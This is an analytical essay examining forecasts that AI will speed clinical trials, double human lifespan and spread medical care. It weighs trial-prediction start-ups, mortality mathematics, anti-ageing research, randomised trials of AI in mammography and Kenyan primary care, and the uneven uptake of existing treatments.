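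Another reform would shorten the gaps between phases. Companies normally send the FDA a trial's results only after collecting and analysing them. In April 2026 the FDA (2026) announced that AstraZeneca and Amgen had begun cancer trials that report agreed signals to the agency as they arise, with the eventual aim of running the phases as one continuous trial. Jeremy Walsh, the FDA's chief AI officer, estimated that this could cut total trial time by 20 to 40 percent, according to The Decoder's *FDA bets on AI and cloud monitoring for clinical trials*. That looks optimistic, because the gaps between trials add up to about 20 months of a typical ten-year programme, so eliminating all of them would save about 17 percent. The rest would have to come from less paperwork during the trials.

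Officials have also tried to speed up the start of Phase 1, where the United States is slower than some competitors. An American company must send the FDA an application with animal, manufacturing and trial data before it gives a new drug to anyone. FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) claims that companies could save 6 to 12 months by sending only the manufacturing data that Phase 1 requires. Under a new pilot, outside research institutions will help companies prepare applications, and the FDA will review the parts as they arrive. The agency plans to choose only eight to ten projects, by 18 December 2026, according to Mondaq's *FDA Launches Expedited IND Pilot Program, Begins Accepting Applications* (2026).

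Australia goes further by having an ethics committee review most early trials. The company notifies the national regulator, which can inspect or stop a trial but doesn't assess the study data beforehand. Companies can give the first dose within five to six weeks and claim a 43.5 percent tax rebate, according to Mondaq's *The Race For Clinical Trials* (2026). Industry leaders told Teslo that trials there start about twice as fast as in the United States. She would like American regulators to copy the system for ordinary drugs, but not for riskier ones such as new gene therapies.

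These measures speed up the learning that happens in early trials, since a company that reached its first patients a year sooner could correct its mistakes a year sooner. But saving 6 to 12 months shortens a path of 12 to 15 years by only 3 to 8 percent, and none of these measures reduces the time it takes for a disease's outcome to appear.

The rules for very rare genetic diseases come closest to Amodei's idea of letting a clear effect replace a large trial. In February 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on its "plausible mechanism" approach for treatments like KJ's. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances A "Plausible Mechanism" Framework For Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) reports that the first study in people may also serve as the main evidence for approval. The legal standard of proof stays the same. The approach works because doctors know which genetic defect causes the disease and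 can often see whether the treatment corrected it, which isn't true of most common diseases.

### Trials on simulated patients

Some companies now simulate a trial on a computer before the real one. BioinvestGPT, a start-up in Copenhagen, uses DNA data to build virtual patients who meet a trial's entry rules, then models how they would respond to the drug. In July 2026 it gave Reuters predictions for several prominent trials, and by October it had been right about five of six, KSL reports. It correctly predicted success for the Moderna and Merck melanoma vaccine and for Vaxcyte's pneumococcal vaccine, a weak benefit for the heart drug Wainua, and failure for Novartis's muscular dystrophy drug del-desiran and for the first trial of Novo Nordisk's heart drug ziltivekimab. It wrongly predicted that pelacarsen would work, and its co-founder said the company had overlooked inherited differences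 in the size of the lipoprotein(a) particle.

Sharing the predictions in advance made the test fair, because the company couldn't adjust them afterwards. But six trials are too few to show much. Someone tossing a coin would get at least five of six right 11 percent of the time, and five correct out of six is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from 36 percent to nearly 100 percent. Four of the six trials had disappointing results, so someone who predicted disappointment every time would have been right four times. Researchers would need about 55 trials to show reliably that a system with 83 percent accuracy does better than always predicting disappointment.

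The accuracy would be valuable if it were real. Suppose 100 drugs are ready for Phase 2 and 30 of them would pass. A system that is right five times in six, for good and bad drugs alike, would select 25 of the good ones and 12 of the bad ones. Companies would run 37 trials instead of 100, and two thirds would succeed. They would also abandon five drugs that work, without ever finding out. Each trial would take as long as before, so the gain would be in throughput, unless trials had been waiting for hospital capacity, in which case they could also start sooner.

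The US government hopes that simulation can also shrink trials. Its SURPASS programme will use digital twins, computer models that stand in for real patients, to simulate results before a trial starts and to reduce the need for large comparison groups, according to BioSpace's *US government launches AI-driven programs to overhaul clinical trials*. This would speed up recruitment, but each patient would still have to take the drug for just as long. A model that wrongly predicted how patients would have fared without treatment could also make an ineffective drug look effective.

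BioinvestGPT has also predicted that two Phase 3 trials of Biogen's lupus drug litifilimab will fail, and that zasocitinib will fail in two bowel diseases. All the results are due by the end of 2026. Andy Plump, Takeda's research chief, has "immense confidence" in how zasocitinib works and doubts that AI can yet make definitive predictions. Diana Gallagher of Biogen pointed out that regulators have approved only two biologic drugs (medicines made from living cells) for lupus, so a system trained on past trials may just have learned to expect failure. For the same reason, correct predictions of failure in these trials would be weak evidence of skill, much weaker than a correct prediction of a success that most experts doubted.

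## Could ageing be slowed and lifespan doubled?

A drug against ageing would be even harder to test than one against lupus, because the result that matters is how long people live. Amodei's boldest health forecast, that AI could help to double the human lifespan to about 150 years, depends on such drugs. PYMNTS reports that he argued at Davos that if an ordinary century of biology would double lifespan, and AI fits that century into five to ten years, then the doubling could come in that time. The argument is weakest in its assumption that an ordinary century of biology would double lifespan.

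Amodei gives several reasons to think lifespan could double. Life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75. Some drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 percent, and some turtles live for 200 years. He concedes in a footnote that slowing ageing is biologically different from curing diseases, and that he is extrapolating from a distance. In another, he accepts that people might double the lifespan within the decade without yet knowing it, because nobody would have had time to grow that old.

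### The rise from 40 to 75

Life expectancy at birth is an average, so deaths in childhood lower it a lot. If a quarter of children die at about age one and everyone else dies at 70, life expectancy is about 53. If medicine prevents all the childhood deaths, life expectancy rises to 70, although no adult lives longer. According to *Perspectives of Homo sapiens lifespan extension*, life expectancy at birth was around 34 in Sweden in 1751, much as it is among hunter-gatherers, yet a person who reached 45 could expect another 20 years.

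Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, measured how much of the later rise came from each age group. In Switzerland, people born in each year from 1900 to 1938 lived on average about half a year longer than those born the year before. Fewer deaths before the age of five account for 46 percent of that gain, and fewer deaths before 20 for 58 percent. Nearly all Swiss children now survive, so medicine can't repeat this part of the rise. The rest came from adults living longer, which could continue.

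Amodei also gets to 150 by treating the rise in life expectancy, from about 40 to 75, as a doubling. The rise was 35 years, and another 35 would bring life expectancy to 110. The most hopeful trend that demographers cite is women's life expectancy in whichever country held the record, which rose by three months a year for 160 years. Another century at that pace would add 25 years and take the record from about 88 to 113. Even if AI perfectly compressed a century of progress, lifespan would then remain far short of 150 unless biologists found a way to extend life that didn't contribute to the past trend.

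### The argument over limits

In 2024 the demographer S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues found that gains in life expectancy had slowed markedly since 1990 in Hong Kong, the United States and the eight countries with the highest life expectancy. On average, 5.1 percent of girls and 1.8 percent of boys born now in these places would live to 100, according to *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, an article on a site run by a longevity charity. The group concluded that "radical life extension", meaning continued gains of about 0.3 years per year, is implausible this century. Amodei forecasts gains many times faster than that.

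Other demographers are less pessimistic about the slowdown. In *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026) tracked life expectancy in 450 regions of Western Europe from 1992 to 2019. In the tenth of regions with the highest life expectancy, gains slowed only a little, and the record-holding regions kept up their pace. Most of the slowdown came from the regions with the lowest life expectancy, where yearly gains for men fell from 129 days in the 1990s to 59 in the 2010s. Those regions still have a lot of room to catch up. But at the record-holders' pace of 82 days a year for men and 49 for women, a century would add about 22 years for men and 13 for women.

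Andrade and colleagues used six methods to forecast the lifespans of people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries. If the old pace had continued, people born in 1980 in the leading country would live to 100 on average. All six methods put the gains 37 to 52 percent below that pace, and no group reaches an average of 100 under any of them. Much of the slowdown is already visible in recorded deaths among children. In a commentary on Olshansky's work, two demographers at the Max Planck Institute accepted that progress will be difficult but wanted more optimistic scenarios considered too (Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research's *The Debate on the Limits of Human Life Extension Continues* (2024)).

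All these forecasts assume that medicine keeps improving roughly as it has, so they aren't evidence against a drug that nobody has invented. Aubrey de Grey, who runs a foundation that works on reversing ageing, complained that the title of Olshansky's paper calls breakthroughs implausible without giving a reason. The paper itself allows for treatments that target ageing. The biologist Steven Austad called it compelling about the past. According to Aventine's *The Billion-Dollar Bet*, Austad blurted out at a conference in 1999 that the first person to live to 150 was already alive, and he and Olshansky have had a bet on it since 2000. Both accept that nobody will live to 150 without a breakthrough in slowing ageing.

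### What curing every disease would add

In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz noticed that an adult's risk of dying rises by a roughly constant percentage with each year of age. *Deciphering death*, a commentary on his paper, describes how biologists later used his equation:

$$\mu(x) = \alpha e^{\beta x}$$

Here *μ(x)* is the death rate at age *x*, *α* sets its starting level and *β* sets how steeply it climbs. The rate doubles every (ln 2)/*β* years, or about every eight years in people, according to *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors*. An 80-year-old is therefore about 32 times as likely to die within the year as a 40-year-old.

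Suppose medicine halved the death rate from every cause at every adult age. Each adult would then face the risk of dying that someone eight years younger faces today, so a 68-year-old would have the risk of a 60-year-old. People would live roughly eight years longer, and each further halving would add another eight.

| Fall in death risk from all causes, at every adult age | Years added, roughly |
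|---|---|
| 10% | 1 |
| 50% | 8 |
| 75% | 16 |
| 90% | 27 |
| 95% | 35 |
| 99% | 53 |
| 99.8% (about 430-fold) | 70 |

Amodei suggests that cancer deaths could fall by 95 percent. If deaths from all other causes, including accidents, also fell by 95 percent, life expectancy would rise from about 80 to 115. Reaching 150 this way would require a 430-fold cut in deaths.

Curing a single disease adds little to life expectancy, because the people it spares are old enough to die soon of something else. Ending a disease that causes a fifth of deaths at every age would add about two and a half years. In the first 19 years of this century, age-adjusted American death rates fell by 37 percent for heart disease and 27 percent for cancer, but life expectancy rose by only 1.9 years (Austad, Kaeberlein and Miller, 2026, *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs*).

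The table is approximate and probably too optimistic. Olshansky and colleagues calculated that one more year of life expectancy would require a 9.5 percent fall in men's death rates, close to the 8 percent that the rule gives, but a 20 percent fall for women, who already live longer. Gavrilova and Gavrilov (2025), in *The Compensation Effect of Mortality*, found that death rates in different populations converge at ages 95 to 100, even when they differ earlier in life, and that this age range has hardly changed in three decades. Past progress has therefore helped the very old much less than the rule assumes. The table could also be too pessimistic, because some researchers think death rates climb more slowly after 80, which would make extra years easier to gain. Others attribute this apparent slowdown to faulty records of very old people's ages.

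### Changing the slope

Death rates from heart disease and cancer both rise by about 10 percent with each year of age, according to *A Comparative Analysis of Aging Across Causes of Death*, so both double roughly every seven years. The simplest explanation for such different diseases rising at the same rate is that ageing drives them both, though it could be a coincidence. If ageing does drive both, treating it would make death rates rise more slowly with age, which would have a much larger effect on lifespan than lowering the rates at every age.

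The next table uses Gompertz's equation to make a rough estimate of how a hypothetical treatment would change lifespan in a population where half of 30-year-olds live past 82. It gives the age that half of the treated people would outlive.

| Effect of the treatment | Started at 30 | Started at 60 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82 | 84 |
| Ageing at half speed | 118 | 94 |
| Ageing at a third of normal speed | 149 | 100 |
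| Ageing stops | over 1,000 | 137 |

Slowing ageing to a third of its normal speed would be enough to reach the forecast lifespan of 150, but only for people who started young. Someone who began the same treatment at 60 could expect to reach about 100. Even a drug that stopped ageing wouldn't get most 60-year-olds to 150, because they would keep a 60-year-old's risk of dying, nearly 1 percent a year, for the rest of their lives. To reach 150, people who are already old would need a treatment that reversed some of their ageing.

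The curve can also become less steep because the longest-lived animals spend more time frail, even though their biological ageing hasn't slowed. Zhang and Gems (2026) found this in a small worm, in *Slowed Gompertzian ageing in long-lived C. elegans results from expansion of decrepitude*. Results in mice look more encouraging. Austad and colleagues know of no treatment that lengthens a mammal's life without also lengthening its healthy life, although laboratories must put down visibly sick mice, so nobody can measure how long the last illness would have lasted.

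### What has worked in animals

Researchers have known since 1935 that rodents live longer if they eat about 30 percent less. The best evidence on drugs comes from a US government programme that tests each one at three sites, in male and female mice of mixed ancestry, and publishes the failures as well. Fourteen drugs or combinations have lengthened life in at least one sex. Rapamycin, which doctors use to stop patients rejecting transplanted organs, raised the median lifespan by 23 percent in males and 26 percent in females. The combination of rapamycin and acarbose, a diabetes drug, raised it by 29 percent in males, the largest gain from any drug treatment in the programme.

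These results support the lower end of Amodei's 25 to 50 percent, though they are for median lifespan in mice and his figure is for maximum lifespan in rats. Some mutations that weaken growth hormone lengthen mouse lives by 40 percent or more, but part of their effect depends on what happens before puberty. If rapamycin lengthened human lives by the same proportion as it does those of female mice, a median lifespan of 82 years would become about 103.

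Most of the drugs still work when mice start them in late middle age, which is important for people, and rapamycin gives essentially its full benefit. Because mixed-ancestry mice mostly die of cancer, rapamycin might be only a cancer drug, but it also reduced nine of ten signs of ageing that researchers checked in organs such as the heart and liver. However, nine of the 14 treatments worked only in males, and nobody knows why. Metformin, a diabetes pill that many people hope will slow ageing, lengthened the lives of mice in earlier work, but the programme couldn't reproduce the result.

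Evidence from animals closer to us is limited. Two long studies of rhesus monkeys on reduced diets had conflicting results. The monkeys that ate less lived longer in one study but not in the other, where the comparison animals were lighter. Austad and colleagues write that no drug is known to slow ageing in humans.

Some turtles can live for two centuries, so a 150-year lifespan is biologically possible for a vertebrate. Naked mole-rats support Amodei's argument better, since they are mammals about the size of mice and can live for more than 30 years. But these species differ from their short-lived relatives in many genes that evolved together and act from birth, so they are weak evidence that a drug could extend an adult human's life to the same degree.

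### A trial that takes decades

A very effective drug usually needs only a small, short trial, but a drug that slows ageing is an exception because its benefit builds up gradually. Suppose researchers recruit people in their late sixties, 10 percent of whom would normally die within five years. A drug that halved the speed of ageing from the first day would cut that only to about 9 percent, because even by the end of the trial the treated group would have aged just two and a half years less than the others. The researchers would need around 13,000 people in each group to detect the difference. If they waited ten years, about 19 percent of the treated group would have died, compared with 23 or 24 percent of the others, and 1,300 per group would be enough. So a company could shorten the trial only by making it enormous, even for a drug far better than any that works in mice. Teslo calls ageing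 the most extreme case of slow trials and says the scale of these trials has been a major deterrent to investment.

Counting illnesses as well as deaths would speed up trials, because illnesses are more common and come earlier. For nearly a decade, a group of scientists has proposed a trial called Targeting Aging with Metformin (TAME), which would measure how long people stay free of several common diseases of old age. They worked out with the FDA that this measure would be acceptable. The trial would cost about $50 million, a tenth of what some osteoporosis trials cost, but nobody has paid for it. One reason is that metformin is off patent and costs little more than aspirin. Scientific opinion has also shifted, and a group choosing a drug today might well prefer another.

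Pet dogs live in the same homes as people but age several times as quickly, so testing in them is faster. A trial of rapamycin in dogs is under way and should be able to detect a 9 percent change in lifespan. Its results would be the first good evidence on whether the mouse result carries over to a larger animal living outside a laboratory.

### Measuring ageing without waiting

Amodei guesses that the field most needs a reliable biomarker, a measurement that shows how someone is ageing, and adds that it must be one people can't game. Hair turns grey with age, for example, but dyeing it doesn't make anyone younger. A drug could likewise change a blood measurement without affecting ageing.

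Many laboratories have built ageing clocks, which estimate a person's age or health from a sample, often from chemical marks on DNA. A clock that guessed everyone's age perfectly would not show how fast they were ageing, because it would give the same answer for a fast-ageing 60-year-old and a slow-ageing one. The useful information is in the clock's errors. The first test of a clock is therefore whether people it estimates to be older than they are die sooner than others of their age. Several clocks pass this test to some extent.

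Before a clock can replace deaths as the outcome measured in a trial, researchers must also show that when a treatment slows the clock, people live longer, and by about as much as the clock implies. Checking this requires several treatments known to slow human ageing and several known not to, but no treatment is known to slow it. Clocks also disagree. In a two-year trial in which people ate less, one measure of the pace of ageing fell slightly while two widely used clocks showed no clear change, and nobody knows which was right. In *Healthy life extension* (2026), the longevity physician Barzilai backs the demand for proof in the survival of mammals rather than "an endless parade of biomarkers".

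Austad and colleagues want to measure how fast an animal is ageing at a given moment. They compare an ordinary ageing clock to a car's odometer, which must be read twice, years apart, to give the speed. They think they have found 12 candidates for a speedometer in mice, such as the level of a liver protein that rises after exercise. These differ from normal in almost all the kinds of slow-ageing mouse they have examined, whether a diet, a drug or a mutation slows the ageing. A full lifespan study in mice takes three to four years and costs $100,000 to $300,000. Testing the candidates takes about a year and perhaps a twentieth of the money.

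Most of this work comes from one laboratory. It hasn't yet shown that the measurements reject drugs that don't work, and one result suggests they may not. Researchers trained a machine-learning model on about 1,000 substances in the blood of male mice, leaving out one of five treatments each time. The model correctly predicted that mice on the omitted treatment would live longer. But it also predicted longer lives for female mice on two drugs that don't extend female lifespan. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the blood of both sexes changes in similar ways, but both predictions would be false positives in a test used to choose drugs.

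People would need a version that works on blood. Austad and colleagues suggest sampling several hundred healthy people at 55 or 60, waiting ten years, and finding out which substances in the first sample predicted who aged fastest. AI could do that analysis quickly, and existing collections of old samples, such as the UK Biobank, could remove much of the wait. But these samples would reveal natural differences between people, so someone would still have to show that a drug that makes a person's blood resemble a slow ager's also makes that person age more slowly.

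### AI and the reprogramming of cells

AI has little data to learn from in this field. AlphaFold trained on about 170,000 protein structures, while the mouse programme has found 14 treatments that lengthen life. Fewer than one in five of the drugs that experts propose for the programme do so, and Austad and colleagues see no evidence that language models choose better. More data would help. One project plans to use robots and AI to test a million treatments on worms for under $5 million, though nobody yet knows how often drugs that work in worms also work in mice.

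The newest human trial aims to make cells younger, which is more ambitious than slowing ageing. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Japan started with 24 genes and found four that together turn an adult cell into something like an embryonic one. A shorter exposure to these genes might make a cell younger without changing its type. *World-first* (Ledford, 2026) reports that in June 2026 doctors treated the first person in a trial of this idea. The treatment, ER-100 from Life Biosciences, uses a disabled virus to carry three of the four genes into nerve cells at the back of the eye in people with glaucoma or a similar disease of the optic nerve.

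The company left out the fourth gene because it is linked to cancer, and chose the eye because harm there should stay local, according to Refractor's *Anti-aging gene therapy makes old cells young again in landmark human trial*. If the genes stay on too long, cells could lose their identity and stop working, or form tumours. The trial will treat about 18 people and mainly test safety. It could show that people tolerate reprogramming in one small tissue, and perhaps that it improves their sight. Treating a whole body would mean reaching most of its cells, which gene therapy can't yet do.

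In August 2025 OpenAI and the start-up Retro Biosciences said that a language model trained on proteins had redesigned two of Yamanaka's factors. The companies reported that the new versions raised signs of reprogramming in laboratory cells more than 50-fold compared with the natural ones. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is a major backer of Retro. A stronger factor might need a smaller dose, but it could also push cells too far more easily, and tests on cells in a dish can't show which effect would matter more in a person. Generations' *The End of Aging as We Know It* reports that Retro's stated goal is ten more years of life. By Gompertz's rule, that is equivalent to cutting the death rate from every cause by 58 percent.

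## Better care from treatments that already exist

People in the richest countries live more than ten years longer than people in the poorest, partly because they get better ordinary medical care. That gap is larger than the ten years Retro wants to add to human life with treatments that don't exist yet. In low- and middle-income countries, 60 percent of deaths from treatable conditions occur among people who had already reached the health system, according to *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). AI could therefore improve health without new discoveries, by helping health workers make fewer mistakes and by getting existing treatments to more people. Randomised trials have found clear evidence that AI in care improves accuracy and reduces workload, but much weaker evidence that it helps patients stay healthier or live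 longer.

### Breast screening in Sweden

In Sweden's breast screening programme, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether software could take over some of this work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to the usual double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the software sorted mammograms by whether they needed one radiologist or two, and marked suspicious areas.

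The researchers mainly wanted to know how many cancers each method missed, so they counted "interval cancers", which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. The table combines the final results from Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, with detection rates from a position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

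| Result | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who got a clear result) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent, which would help even if accuracy hadn't changed. Screening programmes are short of radiologists just as new guidelines recommend screening more age groups, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of the German programme.

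The evidence that AI reduces illness is weaker. Interval cancers were 12 percent less common with AI, but the true effect could be anything from a 35 percent fall to an 18 percent rise. The ecancer article *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nonetheless presents the reduction as an effect of AI. The researchers set out to show only that AI was no more than 20 percent worse, and the result just met that standard.

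Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared over the next two years. Some of the rest would probably have been found at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm. The position paper gives the second possibility less weight because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and hadn't reached the lymph nodes, but slow-growing cancers can also have these features.

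The higher sensitivity doesn't settle the question, because detecting a harmless cancer also raises sensitivity. If AI had found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and the rate of interval cancers had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would still have risen from 74 to 78 percent. The trial has no results on deaths, and a difference might take a decade or more to appear because most women whose cancers are found by screening live for many years.

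### A second opinion in Kenyan clinics

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. In Kenya, clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide much of the primary care. Agweyu and colleagues tested a tool called AI Consult with these officers in 16 Penda Health clinics in and around Nairobi. While an officer typed notes, GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, checked them in the background. The screen showed green for no problem, yellow for a small one or red for a serious one. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to work with the tool and 51 without it, and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days.

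Kenyan family doctors graded 2,000 of the records. The officers with AI were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan, with odds about 70 percent higher for each. Their patients' health outcomes weren't clearly better, though. Treatment failed in 2.2 percent of cases with AI and 2.0 percent without it, counting failures such as persistent symptoms or death.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) instead reports a 23 percent decrease in failures, which it notes was not statistically significant. That figure is adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, which is sensible because the groups worked in different places. At one clinic, officers with AI saw 1,088 patients in the trial and the others saw 401. After adjustment, the odds of failure could have been anywhere from 45 percent lower with AI to 8 percent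 higher. AI also made no clear difference to antibiotic use, malaria prescriptions or new diagnoses of high blood pressure and malnutrition.

Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, told reporters that it would take about 139,000 patients to detect a meaningful difference, 14 times as many as the trial had. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the officer does. Vyonne Njeri, one of the officers, said she saw a four-month-old boy with what she took for a cold. An alert about his heart rate made her listen to his chest, and she heard signs of a heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. Catching one such case could change a child's life and still have no visible effect on a clinic's two-week average.

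The tool cost 4 cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. An earlier study at Penda, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors with AI, but Penda and OpenAI ran it themselves.

Part of the benefit may have been lost because officers didn't act on the advice. The expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92 percent safe and appropriate and 4 percent unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in a fifth of cases. The panel thought the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified 72 percent of the time. A newer model would probably give better advice, but clinics would still have to work out why staff ignore it.

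The evidence that AI saves lives is stronger for sicker patients. In a trial in Taiwan, published in 2024, software read the electrocardiograms of almost 16,000 hospital patients and alerted doctors to those at high risk of dying. Within 90 days, 3.6 percent of the patients in the alert group died, compared with 4.3 percent of the others. The difference was barely statistically significant, so the trial needs repeating. Deaths were common enough among these patients for a trial of ordinary size to detect a difference.

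### Chatbots for patients

Patients can also ask a chatbot directly. In a trial led by Oxford researchers and published in February 2026, 1,298 British adults read descriptions of invented medical problems and were asked to name a likely condition and decide what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a family doctor. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three chatbots or whatever they would normally use at home, often a search engine.

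In one trial, chatbots given descriptions of illnesses directly named a relevant condition about 95 percent of the time. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 35 percent of cases, and chose the right course of action in fewer than 45 percent. They did no better on either measure than people without a chatbot. Users often left out important details, and sometimes chose a wrong answer when the chatbot had also offered the right one. The trial used 2024 models, and the illnesses weren't the participants' own. Still, it is strong evidence against judging medical chatbots by their exam scores.

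Chatbots may do better when a doctor sees the patient afterwards. Another 2026 trial randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two health centres to see a specialist with or without first describing their symptoms to a chatbot called PreA. The chatbot wrote a report for the doctor. Consultations were about 29 percent shorter for patients who had used it on their own, and doctors found the reports useful. This saves doctors time, but the trial didn't measure whether patients recovered faster.

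Google tested a similar system, AMIE, on 100 real patients in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), but without a comparison group. The paper cites evidence that language models sometimes understate how urgent a problem is, and that patients can't always tell whether advice is adequate.

### Do medicines spread once they exist?

Better advice helps only if the patient can get the treatment. Amodei thinks biomedicine has an unusually good record of getting treatments to patients. He calls drug development overly cumbersome, but writes that once drugs exist they "generally are successfully deployed and used". He also guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. The table tests his claim about deployment on five treatments.

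| Treatment, and when it arrived | Share of eligible people reached | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Smallpox vaccine, 1796 | Disease gone by 1977 | Pennies per dose |
| Hepatitis C cure, 2013 | 20% since 2015 | $84,000 a course at its US launch, about $60 for generic versions |
| Gene editing for sickle-cell disease, 2023 | About 0.1% in 2025 | $2.2 million in the United States |
| Weight-loss injections (semaglutide), 2021 | Under 10% by 2030, as WHO projects for this class of drugs | $1,349 a month, US list price |
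| Twice-yearly HIV prevention (lenacapavir), 2025 | Early funding for under 10% | $28,218 a year in the United States, $40 for generics from 2027 |

Smallpox, Amodei's best case, was eradicated, but the last natural infection occurred 181 years after the vaccine was invented. In the late 1950s the disease was still widespread across much of the global south, according to Bunk, a history site. WHO started an eradication programme in 1959 but gave it little money and few staff while concentrating on malaria. KFF Health News reports that some people in South Asia hesitated because the procedure hurt, and that vaccinators had to work around beliefs linking the disease to a goddess.

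The last phase, from 1967, owed a lot to the discovery that vaccinators could stop an outbreak by tracing each patient's contacts and vaccinating them, which took far fewer doses than vaccinating everyone. This supports Amodei's view that smarter planning can speed up a campaign. Governments still had to pay for the campaign before anyone could use the plan.

### Why most people with hepatitis C are still waiting

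The drugs that came too late for Amodei's father cure hepatitis C in about 12 weeks. WHO's *Global Hepatitis Report 2026* (2026) estimates that 47 million people were still living with the infection in 2024 and that it killed about 240,000 that year. The number infected had fallen by a fifth since 2015. If it kept falling by the same number of people each year, it would reach zero in about another 35 years.

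Of the 68 million people eligible for hepatitis C treatment since 2015, doctors had diagnosed 24 million and treated 13 million, according to WHO and EMJ's *Viral Hepatitis*. Of the 55 million untreated people, 44 million, or 80 percent, had no diagnosis. The infection can go unnoticed for decades, and people who don't know they have it won't benefit from a cheap drug.

Egypt's campaign against hepatitis C shows how much faster a country can move. The government screened most of the adult population, treated more than four million people with cheap, locally made drugs, and by 2023 had diagnosed 87 percent of those infected. It used ordinary blood tests and no advanced AI. Software that picked out likely patients from medical records could make such a campaign cheaper, but a government would still have to decide to run it.

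Some infections are hard to prevent for political reasons. People who inject drugs account for about 44 percent of new hepatitis C infections, and WHO reports that programmes hand out an average of 35 clean needles and syringes per person each year, against a target of 300. A better needle wouldn't help much where police or voters object to giving needles out.

Hepatitis B is an even harder case for Amodei's claim, because its vaccine has existed since the early 1980s and costs very little. Worldwide, 84 percent of babies get the full course, but only 45 percent get the dose at birth that protects them from infection by their mothers. In WHO's African region, 17 percent get the birth dose, and 20 of the region's 47 countries hadn't introduced it by 2025. Someone has to give this dose within a day of birth, which is difficult when many babies are born at home. Deaths from hepatitis B have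 risen by 17 percent since 2015, to about 1.1 million a year.

### Gene editing, weight loss and HIV

Casgevy, the gene-editing treatment for sickle-cell disease, is also approved for thalassaemia, another inherited blood disorder. In 2025, according to the Thalassaemia International Federation, 301 people with either disease started the process, 147 had their first cells collected and 64 received the edited cells. Vertex, which sells the treatment, has estimated that about 60,000 people in its markets are eligible.

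Price is one reason for the gap, but the treatment is also gruelling. Doctors collect the patient's blood stem cells, a factory edits them over several months, and the patient then has chemotherapy, which can cause infertility, to clear out the old bone marrow. Vertex attributes Casgevy's uneven sales to the length of this process and to patients choosing when to have the infusion, according to BioSpace's *Vertex, CRISPR Set Lofty Goal for Casgevy Gene Therapy*. Most people with sickle-cell disease live in sub-Saharan Africa, where few hospitals could offer it. An editor injected into the body, like the one that treated baby KJ's liver, would avoid the chemotherapy and the factory. AI might help to design one, but it would be a new treatment and need its own trials.

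WHO expects the gap to persist for weight-loss drugs even if production grows quickly. Factories couldn't keep up with demand for several years after the launch of Wegovy, the semaglutide injection for weight loss, so better manufacturing would have helped. Production costs had much less to do with the American price. Researchers estimated in 2024 that a month's supply of Ozempic, the diabetes version of the drug, could be made for less than $5. In November 2025 Wegovy's manufacturer, Novo Nordisk, cut its price to $349 a month for Americans who pay for it themselves. Semaglutide patents were due to expire in several large countries in 2026, which should lower prices further.

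Lenacapavir protects people from HIV with two injections a year. In a trial of young women in South Africa and Uganda, none of the 2,134 who received it became infected. The American government and the Global Fund, which finances health programmes in poorer countries, at first promised enough for two million people over three years. The UN had wanted 21 million people to be taking some kind of preventive HIV drug by 2025. The planned generic version will cost about a 700th of the American list price, so manufacturing cost can't explain the shortfall. Gilead, the drug's maker, has licensed generics for 120 countries, but not for Brazil, Mexico and some other middle-income countries whose people took part in the trials.

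### Where more intelligence would help

AI could help most with diagnosis and staff shortages. The Swedish trial showed that it can cut radiologists' workload without missing more cancers, within the margin the researchers set. In Kenya, it gave officers with three years' training mostly sound advice for a few cents, but someone still had to put a stethoscope on the baby's chest. AI can't supply the nurses, clinics and blood tests that a hepatitis campaign needs, though it could help each nurse see more patients. It could also cut manufacturing costs for treatments like Casgevy, which are slow and expensive to make for each patient.

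Some drugs are expensive because companies can charge hundreds of times what they cost to make. If AI lowered the cost of research, companies could charge less, and more rival drugs would put pressure on them to do so, but governments and insurers would still negotiate the price.

Amodei recognises the problem of trust and worries that people who refuse AI's benefits could fall further behind. He expects fewer people to refuse over time, because most people eventually adopt health technologies when they are free to choose. But in the United States, the share of children starting school with both doses of the measles vaccine fell from 95.2 percent in 2019–20 to 92.5 percent in 2024–25, although the vaccine is decades old and works very well.

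He also suggests measures that need less cooperation, such as a single-dose malaria vaccine or the release of mosquitoes that can't carry the disease. These could remove much of the work that slows health campaigns today. Releasing the mosquitoes would still require government consent, and the insects can cross into other countries.

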